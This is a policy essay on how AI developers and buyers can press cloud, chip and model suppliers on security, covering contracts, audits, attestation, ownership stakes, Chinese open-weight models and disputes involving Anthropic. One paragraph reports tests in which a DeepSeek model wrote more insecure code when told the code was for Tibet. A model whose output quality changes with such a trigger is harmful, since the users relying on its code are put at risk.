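The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 17, 2025, according to Copla's *DORA Contractual Arrangements Explained*. Article 30 requires their contracts with technology suppliers to cover service levels, subcontracting, where the supplier handles data, and termination rights, among other terms, according to The Art of Service's summary, *DORA-Art.30*. Stricter terms apply to services that support a critical function. The law does not cover AI developers,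 but the list would suit their contracts because DORA's definition of technology services includes rented hardware and updates to firmware, the low-level software built into a device.

The security schedule is the part of a contract that lists the protective measures a supplier must take, and its wording determines what the developer has to prove to show a breach. OpenAI's published terms require suppliers to escort visitors, so footage of a visitor walking alone would prove a breach. OpenAI's data-processing terms require "reasonable and appropriate" measures, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. To prove a breach of those terms, OpenAI would need experts to explain what a careful company would have done, and the supplier would bring its own. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date, so a good schedule probably needs general standards as well.

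These terms are rarely public, but CoreWeave has filed redacted contracts with the US securities regulator. One is its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI for "bare metal" machines, which customers rent without the usual layer of cloud software. Another, apparently with Meta, has exhibits on security standards, maintenance notices and service levels, so CoreWeave has been willing to put security duties in writing for a very large customer. A code of conduct is a weaker tool. OpenAI's code (2026) extends to its suppliers' own suppliers, but OpenAI usually has no contract with those companies and would have to act through the supplier it pays.

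A right to audit lets the developer check a supplier before something goes wrong. According to Bastion's *DORA Contractual Requirements*, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to include unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, at least for critical services. If an inspection would affect other customers, the bank and its supplier may agree on other forms of assurance.

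A developer can use an audit right only if it knows which buildings to inspect. Some banks discovered how many data centers they relied on only when their cloud company had an incident, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Cloud Report*, a February 2023 study of how financial companies use the cloud. Article 30 deals with this by requiring contracts to state the locations and provide for advance notice of changes. Auditors also need permission to run tests, because documents may show only what the supplier intends to do. Some banks wanted test results for security controls, which written documentation did not provide.

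Random audits are better at detecting frequent violations than a single theft. Suppose technicians break the escort rule on 2% of visits, and auditors check the records of 150 randomly chosen visits against camera footage. Their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. If one visit out of 5,000 was a theft, the same audit has only a 3% chance of including it. Both figures assume that the supplier's records are accurate. The contract must also require the supplier to fix the problems auditors find, because otherwise the developer can't do anything about them.

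Suppliers often prefer to provide a summary of an independent auditor's findings. OpenAI's terms on personal data allow it to give customers such a summary in place of an audit where the law permits, but OpenAI reserves the right to inspect its own suppliers' facilities.

To enforce a breach-notice clause, the developer has to prove when the supplier learned of the breach. The 48-hour deadline in OpenAI's terms covers suspected incidents too, so a supplier can't wait until it is certain. But the evidence of what the supplier suspected is in its own emails and alert logs. A developer can collect some evidence itself, for example by leaving a decoy password on a rented machine. If someone uses the password, the developer knows there was an intruder and roughly when, though it must still show that the supplier noticed. Article 30 also requires suppliers to help with incidents for free or at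 a price fixed in advance. Without such a term, a developer might have to negotiate access to logs while the intruder was still active.

To check whether a supplier met a deadline for repairs, the developer needs three dates: when someone discovered the flaw, when the supplier learned that its own systems had it, and when the supplier fixed it. The developer can often find these dates for a well-known flaw. After serious flaws in the widely used software Log4j were disclosed in December 2021, the major cloud companies told customers how far their repairs had progressed. But the developer may never hear of a flaw that the supplier finds internally.

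The Treasury also noted that a cloud company usually fixes a flaw in its shared systems for all its customers or for none. A developer that wants flaws in those systems fixed within 14 days is therefore asking the company to change how it serves everyone. That may make the request harder to grant, but other customers may want the same thing. The company can agree to a separate schedule for machines that only one developer uses.

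Termination for cause lets a developer end a contract early because the supplier broke it. A developer with take-or-pay commitments may have no other way to stop paying, so the definition of a serious breach can matter more to it than anything in the security schedule. Typically the developer has to prove the breach, show that it was serious, give notice, and wait while the supplier tries to correct it. If model weights are stolen, the supplier can fix the security flaw but can't retrieve the copy. Unless the contract specifies whether fixing the flaw is a sufficient correction, the companies may argue about it for months while the developer keeps paying.

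Article 28 of DORA sets a lower threshold for leaving a supplier. A bank must be able to leave if there is evidence of weaknesses in how the supplier manages technology risks, even if those weaknesses have not yet caused harm. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, notes that companies also need an exit strategy for critical services. The Treasury found that most banks' exit plans would take months or years to carry out, so a right to leave at once may have little practical value.

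According to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*, OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after an attacker stole customer data from the company in November 2025. Mixpanel had analyzed how people used OpenAI's developer website. Web analytics is easy to buy elsewhere, so this is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if Oracle had a similar breach.

Damages are probably the hardest remedy to obtain. Under OpenAI's terms, a supplier whose violation of the security measures caused an incident must reimburse OpenAI, up to the contract's limits on liability. OpenAI would have to prove the violation, that it caused the incident, and the size of the loss. If stolen weights appeared online and five cloud companies had copies, OpenAI would first have to show whose copy was stolen. There is no agreed way to value a stolen model, and a small neocloud couldn't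 pay for the loss of a leading one.

In one contract, CoreWeave promises to cover third-party claims against the customer over a security incident, except to the extent that the customer caused it. If thieves took users' conversations and the users sued the developer, CoreWeave would have to pay. The developer would need a separate term to recover its own loss from a stolen model.

Small payments that are nearly certain can influence a supplier more than large ones that are unlikely. Suppose a neocloud saves $12 million a year by patching in 60 days when it promised 14. The delay creates a 2% yearly chance of a theft, the developer has a 25% chance of proving the cause, and the contract caps damages at $400 million. The neocloud then expects to pay

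2% × 25% × $400 million = $2 million a year,

so a company that cares only about money will patch slowly. Now suppose the contract also charges it $20,000 for each day that a serious flaw stays open past the deadline. With 20 flaws a year, each 46 days late, the charges come to $18.4 million, and the neocloud does better by patching on time. If the developer can detect only half of the late repairs, the charges fall to $9.2 million. Even with the expected damages added, patching slowly is cheaper again.

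American courts generally enforce such charges only if they are a reasonable estimate of the harm. Internet and Technology Law, a law firm's blog, reports that customers often have to complete burdensome paperwork to collect cloud companies' standard credits for poor service. Some contracts also free the cloud company from all liability for a security problem if the customer did not follow the company's security requirements.

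### What banks could negotiate

Large banks are rich, have experienced lawyers and answer to regulators who care about security, yet even the largest told the Treasury that they had difficulty negotiating with the three big American cloud companies. One bank, an early cloud user, received a draft contract that would have let the cloud company end the service at any time without notice. The bank refused and eventually got a notice period, a modest result for a customer with such resources.

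According to the Treasury, cloud companies have a strong incentive to avoid individual terms because they serve many customers in many countries. Some contracts contained no specific procedures for reporting incidents and no target recovery time. Smaller banks found negotiations even less flexible. One could not get the backup arrangement it wanted because it was too small for the supplier to include it in the normal service.

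Larger banks reported sometimes getting better treatment on audit rights and access to information. Some banks also thought that audit rights were easier to obtain abroad than in the United States, and they credited foreign rules that require banks to obtain them, such as the European Banking Authority's guidelines. A bank that cannot legally sign without an audit clause can credibly threaten to walk away, which fits the economist Thomas Schelling's argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain from being unable to give way.

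An AI developer could try to bind itself with a public safety policy that forbids it to store weights with a supplier that refuses inspections. The supplier would find this less convincing than a law, because it knows the developer can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026. A law that required an inspection clause would also let small developers make the same argument as large ones.

Cloud companies raised some reasonable objections, telling the Treasury that repeated physical audits often added little security and were hard to accommodate in buildings that many customers share. Some disputes became easier to resolve as the companies learned why regulators wanted particular terms. In July 2024, the Treasury released further guidance on what to consider in cloud contracts, as Nextgov's *Treasury looks to help the financial sector move to the cloud* (2024) reports.

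The Treasury relied on interviews and didn't count how many banks obtained each clause. The largest AI developers also buy far more computing than a bank and often rent whole buildings, so the objection about shared sites is weaker for them. They can probably get better terms than the banks did, but a smaller developer on a shared cloud has less reason to expect that.

Omdia (2026), a technology research firm, audited 50 neoclouds and found that over a third minimize their contractual liability and 43% were trying to hire network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps. A developer may therefore face a supplier that lacks the staff to prevent a failure and has limited what it would pay afterwards. However, the audit was mainly about networks, and Omdia does not explain in its announcement what counts as minimizing liability. A large customer may also be able to negotiate the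 limits away, because one customer can matter so much to a neocloud. CoreWeave's promise to cover third-party claims suggests that at least one customer has done so.

### Rights that cloud investors hold over developers

Ownership can give a company rights that a customer doesn't have, such as votes on directors or information about the other company's plans. In the largest AI partnerships, these rights have mostly belonged to the cloud companies. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) summarizes what its staff learned from internal documents and other evidence, mostly up to September 2024.

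The cloud companies held significant stakes in the developers and had rights to a share of their revenue. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before the model launched on its partner's cloud. Cloud companies also had access to some of the developers' technology, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

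These rights weaken a developer's position even when they are unrelated to security. At least one cloud company saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial information. A supplier with such figures can estimate whether the developer could afford to leave. The developer seldom knows as much about the supplier's other customers. One cloud company also wrote internally that it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money, so it expected at least to recover what it had spent on them.

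The developers got discounts, engineering help and a part in designing the cloud companies' chips. The design work seems the most useful for security, because a developer that helps plan a chip can ask for protections before the design is final. The suppliers also had reasons to keep their partners satisfied. At least one wanted to ensure that a major developer did not train only on a competitor's chips, and another recorded that its partnership had attracted customers.

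The FTC staff did not list any developer rights to inspect data centers or set patching deadlines. They were studying competition and withheld business secrets, so developers may well have had such rights. The partnerships have also changed a great deal since 2024.

### The British test of material influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has looked closely at how much power Microsoft had over OpenAI. It wanted to know whether the partnership was close enough to count as a merger. British law recognizes three levels of what it calls control:

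- a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes
- de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority
- material influence, the ability to affect that policy significantly without determining it

Material influence is effectively a form of leverage. An investor can gain it through votes or board seats, but a customer or supplier can also have it. In AI cases, the CMA asks whether an arrangement makes one company so dependent on another that the second can influence or control the first's commercial policy. Commercial policy here means how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy.

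The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (March 2025) concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft had few formal rights and could not appoint a director. It had less than an hour's notice before OpenAI announced in November 2023 that it had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft then temporarily hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and Altman returned to OpenAI within days. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that Microsoft had not driven events.

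Supplying OpenAI's computing gave Microsoft influence that its formal rights did not. Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI because it had long been OpenAI's only cloud provider and OpenAI's computing needs were growing fast. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its potential means of influence. The CMA judged that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy, partly because new terms in January 2025 let OpenAI get some computing from other providers.

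Anyone who judged Microsoft's influence by board seats would have badly underestimated it. To see how the partnership worked, the CMA needed the companies' internal documents, which outsiders can't demand. By the same reasoning, a developer could have material influence over a neocloud that depends on its orders, even without owning shares. However, the material influence test concerns commercial policy, so a developer that meets it might be able to change a neocloud's plans for a new data center but not who controls access to an existing one.

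### Shares in a supplier

Some suppliers give shares to their customers. In October 2025, AMD issued OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each until October 2030 (AMD, *Form 8-K*, 2025). OpenAI earns the right in stages, the first after AMD delivers one gigawatt of chips and the last only if purchases reach six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, up to $600.

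AMD had about 1.62 billion shares at the time, according to The Decoder, so OpenAI would own 9% of the company if AMD issued all the shares covered by the warrant. International accounting rules normally presume that an investor has significant influence only if it holds at least 20% of the votes. OpenAI gets no votes from the warrant until it uses it to buy shares. As a shareholder, it could then vote on directors and major transactions, but not on how AMD tests its firmware.

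The warrant may even reduce OpenAI's leverage, because OpenAI loses some of the shares if it buys chips elsewhere. AMD has not disclosed the exact vesting schedule. If the sixth gigawatt earned OpenAI a sixth of the shares, and AMD's share price had reached $600, OpenAI would give up about $16 billion by placing that order with Nvidia instead. AMD therefore has less reason to fear that OpenAI will leave over a safety requirement. OpenAI also loses any unearned shares if AMD ends the supply agreement early because OpenAI broke it. The published terms contain no matching penalty for AMD if it ships chips with a security flaw, although the supply agreement might contain one.

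AMD accepted these terms to win a very large customer, and the size of OpenAI's order gives AMD a reason to listen to it. That reason would be just as strong if AMD had offered a discount instead.

### Replacing a supplier's promise with technical control

A developer doesn't need a supplier to keep a promise if it can make the forbidden act impossible. Confidential computing, also called encryption in use, keeps the weights of a running model readable only inside a protected part of the machine. The developer holds the key and releases it only after attestation, in which a chip proves what it is running:

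1. As the machine starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware and other protected software that it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The developer's key server sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as new.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key that only that chip holds and that its manufacturer has certified.
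4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of versions that the developer has approved.
5. If both are right, the server sends the key to the weights in a form that only the protected part of the machine can open.

A technician with an administrator's password can then no longer simply copy the weights from memory. The developer also gains some control over patching. If it removes an old firmware version from its list, machines still running that version can't get the key when they next request it. The cloud company still has to install the update, and until it does, the developer may be paying for machines it can't use.

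Physical access remains a problem because someone who can open a machine may be able to attach equipment to its memory or tamper with the chip. Researchers have defeated some protected processors this way. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which writes the firmware and certifies the keys. If the firmware has a hidden flaw, the chip can correctly report that it is running the approved version and still expose the weights.

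A developer can gain more control by owning or leasing the chips, or by running the whole site. Anthropic, for example, leases Google-designed chips through Broadcom. A lease may leave repairs to the owner's technicians, so how much control the developer gets depends on the lease terms. The last two columns of the table apply when the developer's own staff run the machines.

| Safety requirement | Encryption in use, with attestation | Own or leased chips in another company's building | Own building and chips |
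|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the supplier's people from copying the weights | Blocks most access through software. Physical attacks remain | The developer chooses who runs the machines. The landlord still controls the doors | The developer chooses guards and technicians. Its own insiders remain a risk |
| Keep other customers out | Protects the weights in memory, but not the supplier's network | Nobody else uses the machines, though others may use the building | No other customers |
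| Patch quickly | The developer can refuse to use outdated machines. The supplier must install the fix | The developer installs fixes. The chip maker must write them | Same as for chips in another company's building |
| Report breaches | Still up to the supplier | The developer watches the machines. The landlord must report break-ins | The developer watches both. The chip maker must report flaws in its products |
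| Announce changes | Reveals changes to the software that the chip checks, but not to staff or locks | The developer decides on changes to the machines, the landlord on changes to the building | The developer decides on both |
| Bind sub-suppliers | No effect | The developer may deal directly with the chip company, but seldom with that company's suppliers | The same, and it must also bind its own builders and guards |

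A developer still has to do some bargaining to use these methods. A cloud company has to offer machines with the protection switched on, and a landlord has to allow the developer's locks and cameras. But the developer needs to win these points only once, ideally before it signs, whereas it has to keep checking a promise to patch within 14 days for as long as the contract lasts.

Taking over a supplier's tasks can also make security worse. According to the Treasury, most publicly reported cloud incidents resulted from customers' choices, often because they had set up their systems incorrectly. The Treasury also noted that a large cloud company's scale may help it patch newly discovered flaws faster. A developer with a few hundred security staff might protect a building less well than Amazon or Google would, especially in its first years.

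A developer that runs its own data centers still depends on its chip maker for firmware. It can delay or refuse an update but usually can't install its own replacement, because the chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. For most developers, that manufacturer is Nvidia. A developer that designs its own chips can also write the firmware, but still has to trust the factory that makes the chips.

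## Influence over the suppliers of AI models

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can't take over much of its supplier's work unless it has the weights. Companies usually get access to a model in one of three ways. They can send their users' questions to the model maker's own interface or to a cloud company that runs a copy of the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning its maker publishes the weights, they can also download it and run it themselves.

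| | Model maker's interface | Cloud company | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer can demand | Whatever its contract with the maker includes. Small buyers get standard terms | Whatever its contract with the cloud company includes, subject to the maker's conditions | Almost nothing. There is usually only a license |
| What it can change | Its instructions to the model, and sometimes some extra training | The same, plus settings for storage and access | Anything, including the safeguards |
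| What it can inspect | The model's answers | The answers, and the cloud company's logs of the buyer's own use | The weights and every step of the calculation, but seldom the training data |
| What it can refuse | A new version, until the maker retires the old one | The same, and also storage of its data, if it gives up some models | Any new version, for as long as it likes |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells models from several makers through a service called Bedrock. According to an expert's answer on AWS re:Post, its question-and-answer site, AWS copies each maker's software into accounts that the maker can't enter. The maker therefore doesn't normally see customers' questions or the model's answers. Buyers can also forbid Bedrock to store their data, but Bedrock then blocks their requests to any model whose maker requires storage, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

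Customers can't avoid such a condition by moving to another cloud, because Anthropic applies its rules for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, according to its *Covered Models*. Customers can also lose access to a model despite having a contract with a big cloud company. In June 2026, a government order required Anthropic to switch off its top models, and it asked AWS to revoke access to Claude Fable 5 for all users. Customers had been able to use the model for three days, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

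### Downloaded weights and the House report on Chinese models

A company that downloads a model's weights usually pays the maker nothing, and the maker may not know the company exists, so the company has almost no leverage over how the maker trains the next version. However, it has wide control over its own copy. It can retrain the model, add filters, keep one version for years and run any test it likes, and the maker can't switch the copy off.

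On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support, and Anysphere built the main model for its coding program, Cursor, on a Moonshot AI model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The food delivery company DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models.

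*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that these companies told the chairs they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models accessed through an interface can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. The chairs did not calculate what a company pays to run a model on its own machines. Airbnb said proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight models "full flexibility".

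In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Most of those customers probably had little control over the model, because OpenRouter sends requests to copies that other companies run. Customers using such a copy get the low price, but they can't retrain the model or stop the host from replacing it. The 60% figure excludes copies on private machines, where buyers have the most control.

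A buyer that controls its own copy of a model still inherits the model's faults. In a letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited tests by the security company CrowdStrike of a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. CrowdStrike ran the model from its published weights and found serious flaws in 19% of the code it wrote. When CrowdStrike added to the instructions that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. A buyer would have missed this increase if it had not mentioned Tibet in its own tests. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had planned the increase, which may be a side effect of training.

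The buyer also must do the work that the maker does for a hosted model, such as watching for misuse and fixing faults. DoorDash told the chairs that it treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping safeguards. It also checks the model's files against a digital fingerprint. A match shows that nobody has altered the files since the maker published them, but not that the original model was sound.

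The chairs warn that ordinary security tests may miss problems in Chinese models. Uren finds this vague because any AI system can have hidden problems, and companies should prepare for them wherever a model was made. That seems right about detection, but the remedies differ. A company can press the maker to repair a hidden fault in a model it pays for, but if it downloaded the model for free, it has to repair the fault alone or stop using the model.

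Chinese law requires companies to assist the public security authorities on request, according to the letter to Airbnb. This is a serious concern for a buyer that sends its data to an interface in China, and possibly for what goes into future models. It matters much less for a copy of a model on the buyer's own isolated machines, which cannot send anything back.

Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to CNBC's account in Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor can do this at its own pace because Moonshot can't withdraw the copy Cursor already has. But Moonshot could stop publishing weights, and Cursor would have no influence over that decision and be left with an aging model. The chairs recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and starting a national program to produce American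 open-weight models. The program seems more useful to private companies, since a ban alone doesn't give them another model to download.

Open-weight models can also help companies that never download one. In a July statement, the House Homeland Security Committee recognized that such models offer an alternative to relying on a few proprietary makers. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). A buyer that has already tested a downloaded model on its own work can more credibly threaten to leave its current supplier.

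### Anthropic's largest customers

Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Reuters. That comes to about $550 million each. The New Republic reports that two customers account for about a fifth of revenue and are widely believed to be SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026, and Microsoft.

Anthropic has probably become less dependent on individual customers since 2025. According to Sacra, no customer provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together provided about 25%. Two customers could still have provided a fifth of revenue, but only if each provided close to 10% and the other three provided much less. In the third quarter, the top five's share was lower, at 21%.

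A customer with a 12% buyer share should, by that measure alone, have a good deal of influence over Anthropic. It may also be able to leave more easily than Anthropic could leave its cloud providers. Reuters reported that many of Anthropic's biggest customers have no long-term contracts and could cut their spending at any time. Anthropic's take-or-pay deals, by contrast, commit it to paying for years.

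However, if one large customer left, Anthropic could probably sell much of the freed capacity to others. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, and around 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over those 12 months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

SpaceX and Microsoft also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, and either could harm it more by withdrawing that capacity than by buying less of Claude. If they are Anthropic's two largest customers, their share of its sales measures only part of their influence. A software company that spent as much on Claude but had no data centers would have much less influence.

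### How Windsurf lost access to Claude

A model maker may cut off a customer's access with little notice, as Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, found in 2025. That spring, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In May, Anthropic released Claude 4 without giving Windsurf direct access. In early June, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the earlier Claude models, with less than five days' notice.

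Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, wrote that the company had wanted to pay for its full capacity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships. Both explanations are plausible, and neither concerns Windsurf's conduct as a customer. After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, Cognition, another AI company, bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude.

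Windsurf could easily switch models technically, since it already offered several, and it promoted Google's Gemini as a substitute. But many programmers wanted Claude in particular and could get it from Windsurf's competitors. A company that resells a model therefore has to consider whether its users would accept another one, as well as whether its engineers could connect it. An insurer whose clerks never see which model they are using has more freedom to switch.

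Early access to models is a third possible proxy for influence. It would have given Windsurf a warning, because the company was excluded from the Claude 4 launch about two weeks before the larger cut. A maker that lets a customer try a model before release presumably values that customer, who can report faults while they are still easy to fix. The financial technology company FIS, for example, tests Anthropic's models against its own systems through Project Glasswing, a program for selected organizations. But Anthropic decides who takes part and could end the arrangement. A customer that has planned its next product around early access also has more to lose in a dispute, so early access may indicate dependence as much as influence.

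### Customers who objected to data storage

Customers can use their leverage to oppose a safeguard as well as to improve safety. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it began storing all questions and answers for 30 days, even for businesses whose contracts had promised no storage. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it can't detect attackers who spread their work over many sessions and accounts, or who use stolen passwords, if it checks each exchange separately and then deletes it.

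At first, customers on Bedrock had to let AWS send their data to Anthropic, where staff might review it. InfoQ reported that Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, told readers Bedrock had been valuable because it stood between companies and model makers. Hospitals that had a legal agreement with AWS on patient data did not know whether they now needed one with Anthropic. The setting that allowed sharing went live with the model, so security teams had no time to block it first.

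Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. Microsoft told its own employees not to use it for work the day after the launch, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), though Mentat is a little-known site. Refusing was fairly easy because customers could stay with Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such rule. Anthropic discussed the retention problem in its S-1, and Zvi lists it among several likely reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter.

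Anthropic changed the rule on September 1, twelve weeks after introducing it. It had worked on a replacement with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The new system will let businesses keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will still search the data for signs of misuse, but it will send its warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee will have to see them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the models without any storage. AWS has also stopped sharing customers' data with model makers and does any required human review itself.

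Buyer share would have been a poor predictor of this outcome, since none of those banks is known to be among Anthropic's largest customers. They acted together, and many regulated companies face strict rules about who may see certain information. Like the banks that needed audit clauses from their cloud companies, they could credibly say that they could not accept the terms. They also had an alternative, because OpenAI had introduced a similar system in August, according to The Stack.

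It is hard to judge whether the customers made anyone less safe. The new system should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to know, but it would work badly if the person who receives the warnings is misusing the model. During the transition, nobody can search for patterns across sessions at customers that store nothing, though Anthropic's filters still check each request. But the original rule would have given Anthropic a month of confidential text from hospitals and banks, which a single break-in could have exposed. Anthropic has published few technical details, so outsiders can't compare the two risks closely.

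Under its terms, Anthropic can also change or withdraw the option to store nothing, including in response to misuse.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US Department of Defense would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which keeps Claude out of defense work.

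The government argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses a tool, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto operations. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, since a supplier that disapproved of an operation might alter or disable the model. Anthropic denied in court that it could do this to a model already running on the military's systems.

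Anthropic argues that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that its engineers are well placed to know this. It also argues that AI can combine scattered, legally obtained records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that lawmakers did not foresee this. On this view, a promise to act lawfully does not rule out the uses that worry Anthropic most.

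Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law, and accepted the argument about security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

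The Pentagon's power over Anthropic came from the government's ability to keep a company's products out of other firms' defense contracts. Buyer share would understate that power, because the Pentagon's July 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year was about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Anthropic still went to court rather than give up the two limits. The Pentagon could impose a large cost without getting what it had asked for. This is a reason to treat a customer's power to punish a supplier separately from its ability to change the supplier's conduct.

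If the military ran a model from downloaded weights, a supplier could not alter or disable it, but the military could remove any safeguards the model's maker had built in.

### What EU law requires model makers to disclose

Small buyers can rarely bargain as the banks or the Pentagon did. In the European Union, the AI Act gives them some information regardless of their size. Article 53 has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027. A maker must give companies that plan to build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do, and must keep it up to date. The minimum contents include:

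- the tasks the model is meant for and the maker's rules on acceptable use
- its design, size and license, and the form and maximum length of its inputs and outputs
- what a buyer needs technically to connect it to a product
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the maker selected it

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model makers for breaches, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to answer a buyer's reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

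These duties cover few of the safety requirements that a buyer might have. A maker doesn't have to warn its customers before it retunes a model, and Article 53 sets no deadline for repairing flaws. Makers of the most capable models must protect those models against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to buyers. The documentation duty also doesn't apply to models released under a free and open license with published weights, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. A company that downloads a smaller open-weight model may therefore get only the documentation that the maker chose to publish.

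Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The company that makes the program and the supplier of the model inside it must sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply with the law. This requirement also covers open-weight general-purpose models, although their makers would struggle to sign an agreement with everyone who downloads them. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems, including Article 25, until December 2027. Even once the rules apply, a model maker that finds the requirement too burdensome can refuse to sell its model for high-risk uses, and a small buyer could do little to change that decision.

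## Whether buyer share and relationship length predict compliance in other industries

Outsiders can't check whether a cloud company's largest customers get the fastest patches, because the contracts and maintenance records are secret. Clothing and electronics brands, however, have let researchers see similar records. Since the 1990s, many brands have asked their supplier factories to follow codes of conduct on pay, working hours and safety. An auditor visits for a day or two, inspects the building, reads pay records, interviews workers and lists the violations. A researcher who also knows how much the brand buys from each factory, and how long it has done so, can test whether either is associated with better compliance.

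*Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) cites many studies in which most suppliers fell short of their customers' standards, a discouraging result for buyers. One of these, *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007), used audits of over 800 of Nike's suppliers in 51 countries, from 1998 to 2005, to examine whether monitoring had improved working conditions.

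Buyers cause some of these violations themselves. Nike determined that its own purchasing practices had led factories to break its limits on overtime. *Looking in the Wrong Places?*, a study of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP), traces persistent excess working hours to the policies of buyers and their main suppliers. A customer that buys much of a factory's output may therefore have great influence and still get poor compliance, because its rush orders make its code of conduct harder to follow.

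### How much Hewlett-Packard spent

HP gave researchers more than 500 of its audit reports, most of them by its own staff. *Production goes global, compliance stays local* (Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues, 2015) uses 484 of these, covering 261 factories in 14 countries. To find out what predicts compliance, the researchers analyzed the latest audit of each of the 137 factories that HP had audited at least twice. A factory's score on a section of the code is the percentage of items in that section on which auditors found no violation, major or minor.

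The table shows the difference in score, in percentage points, associated with each feature of a factory, holding the other features constant. Standard errors are in parentheses, and the true difference is probably within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Feature of the factory | Labor | Health and safety | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among HP's 100 largest suppliers by spending | +1 (5) | +3 (6) | +2 (4) |
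| Makes specialized goods rather than commodities | −1 (5) | 0 (5) | −6 (4) |
| Each additional audit | −5 (3) | −6 (4) | 0 (3) |
| Sent managers to HP's training program | +4 (8) | +11 (8) | −5 (7) |
| Publishes a social responsibility report | +3 (6) | +7 (6) | +7 (5) |
| In another developing country rather than China | +26 (6) | +31 (6) | +13 (4) |
| In a high-income country rather than China | +40 (4) | +29 (7) | +12 (5) |

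Being one of HP's 100 largest suppliers made almost no difference to compliance. The labor estimate is compatible with anything from about 9 points worse to 11 points better, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

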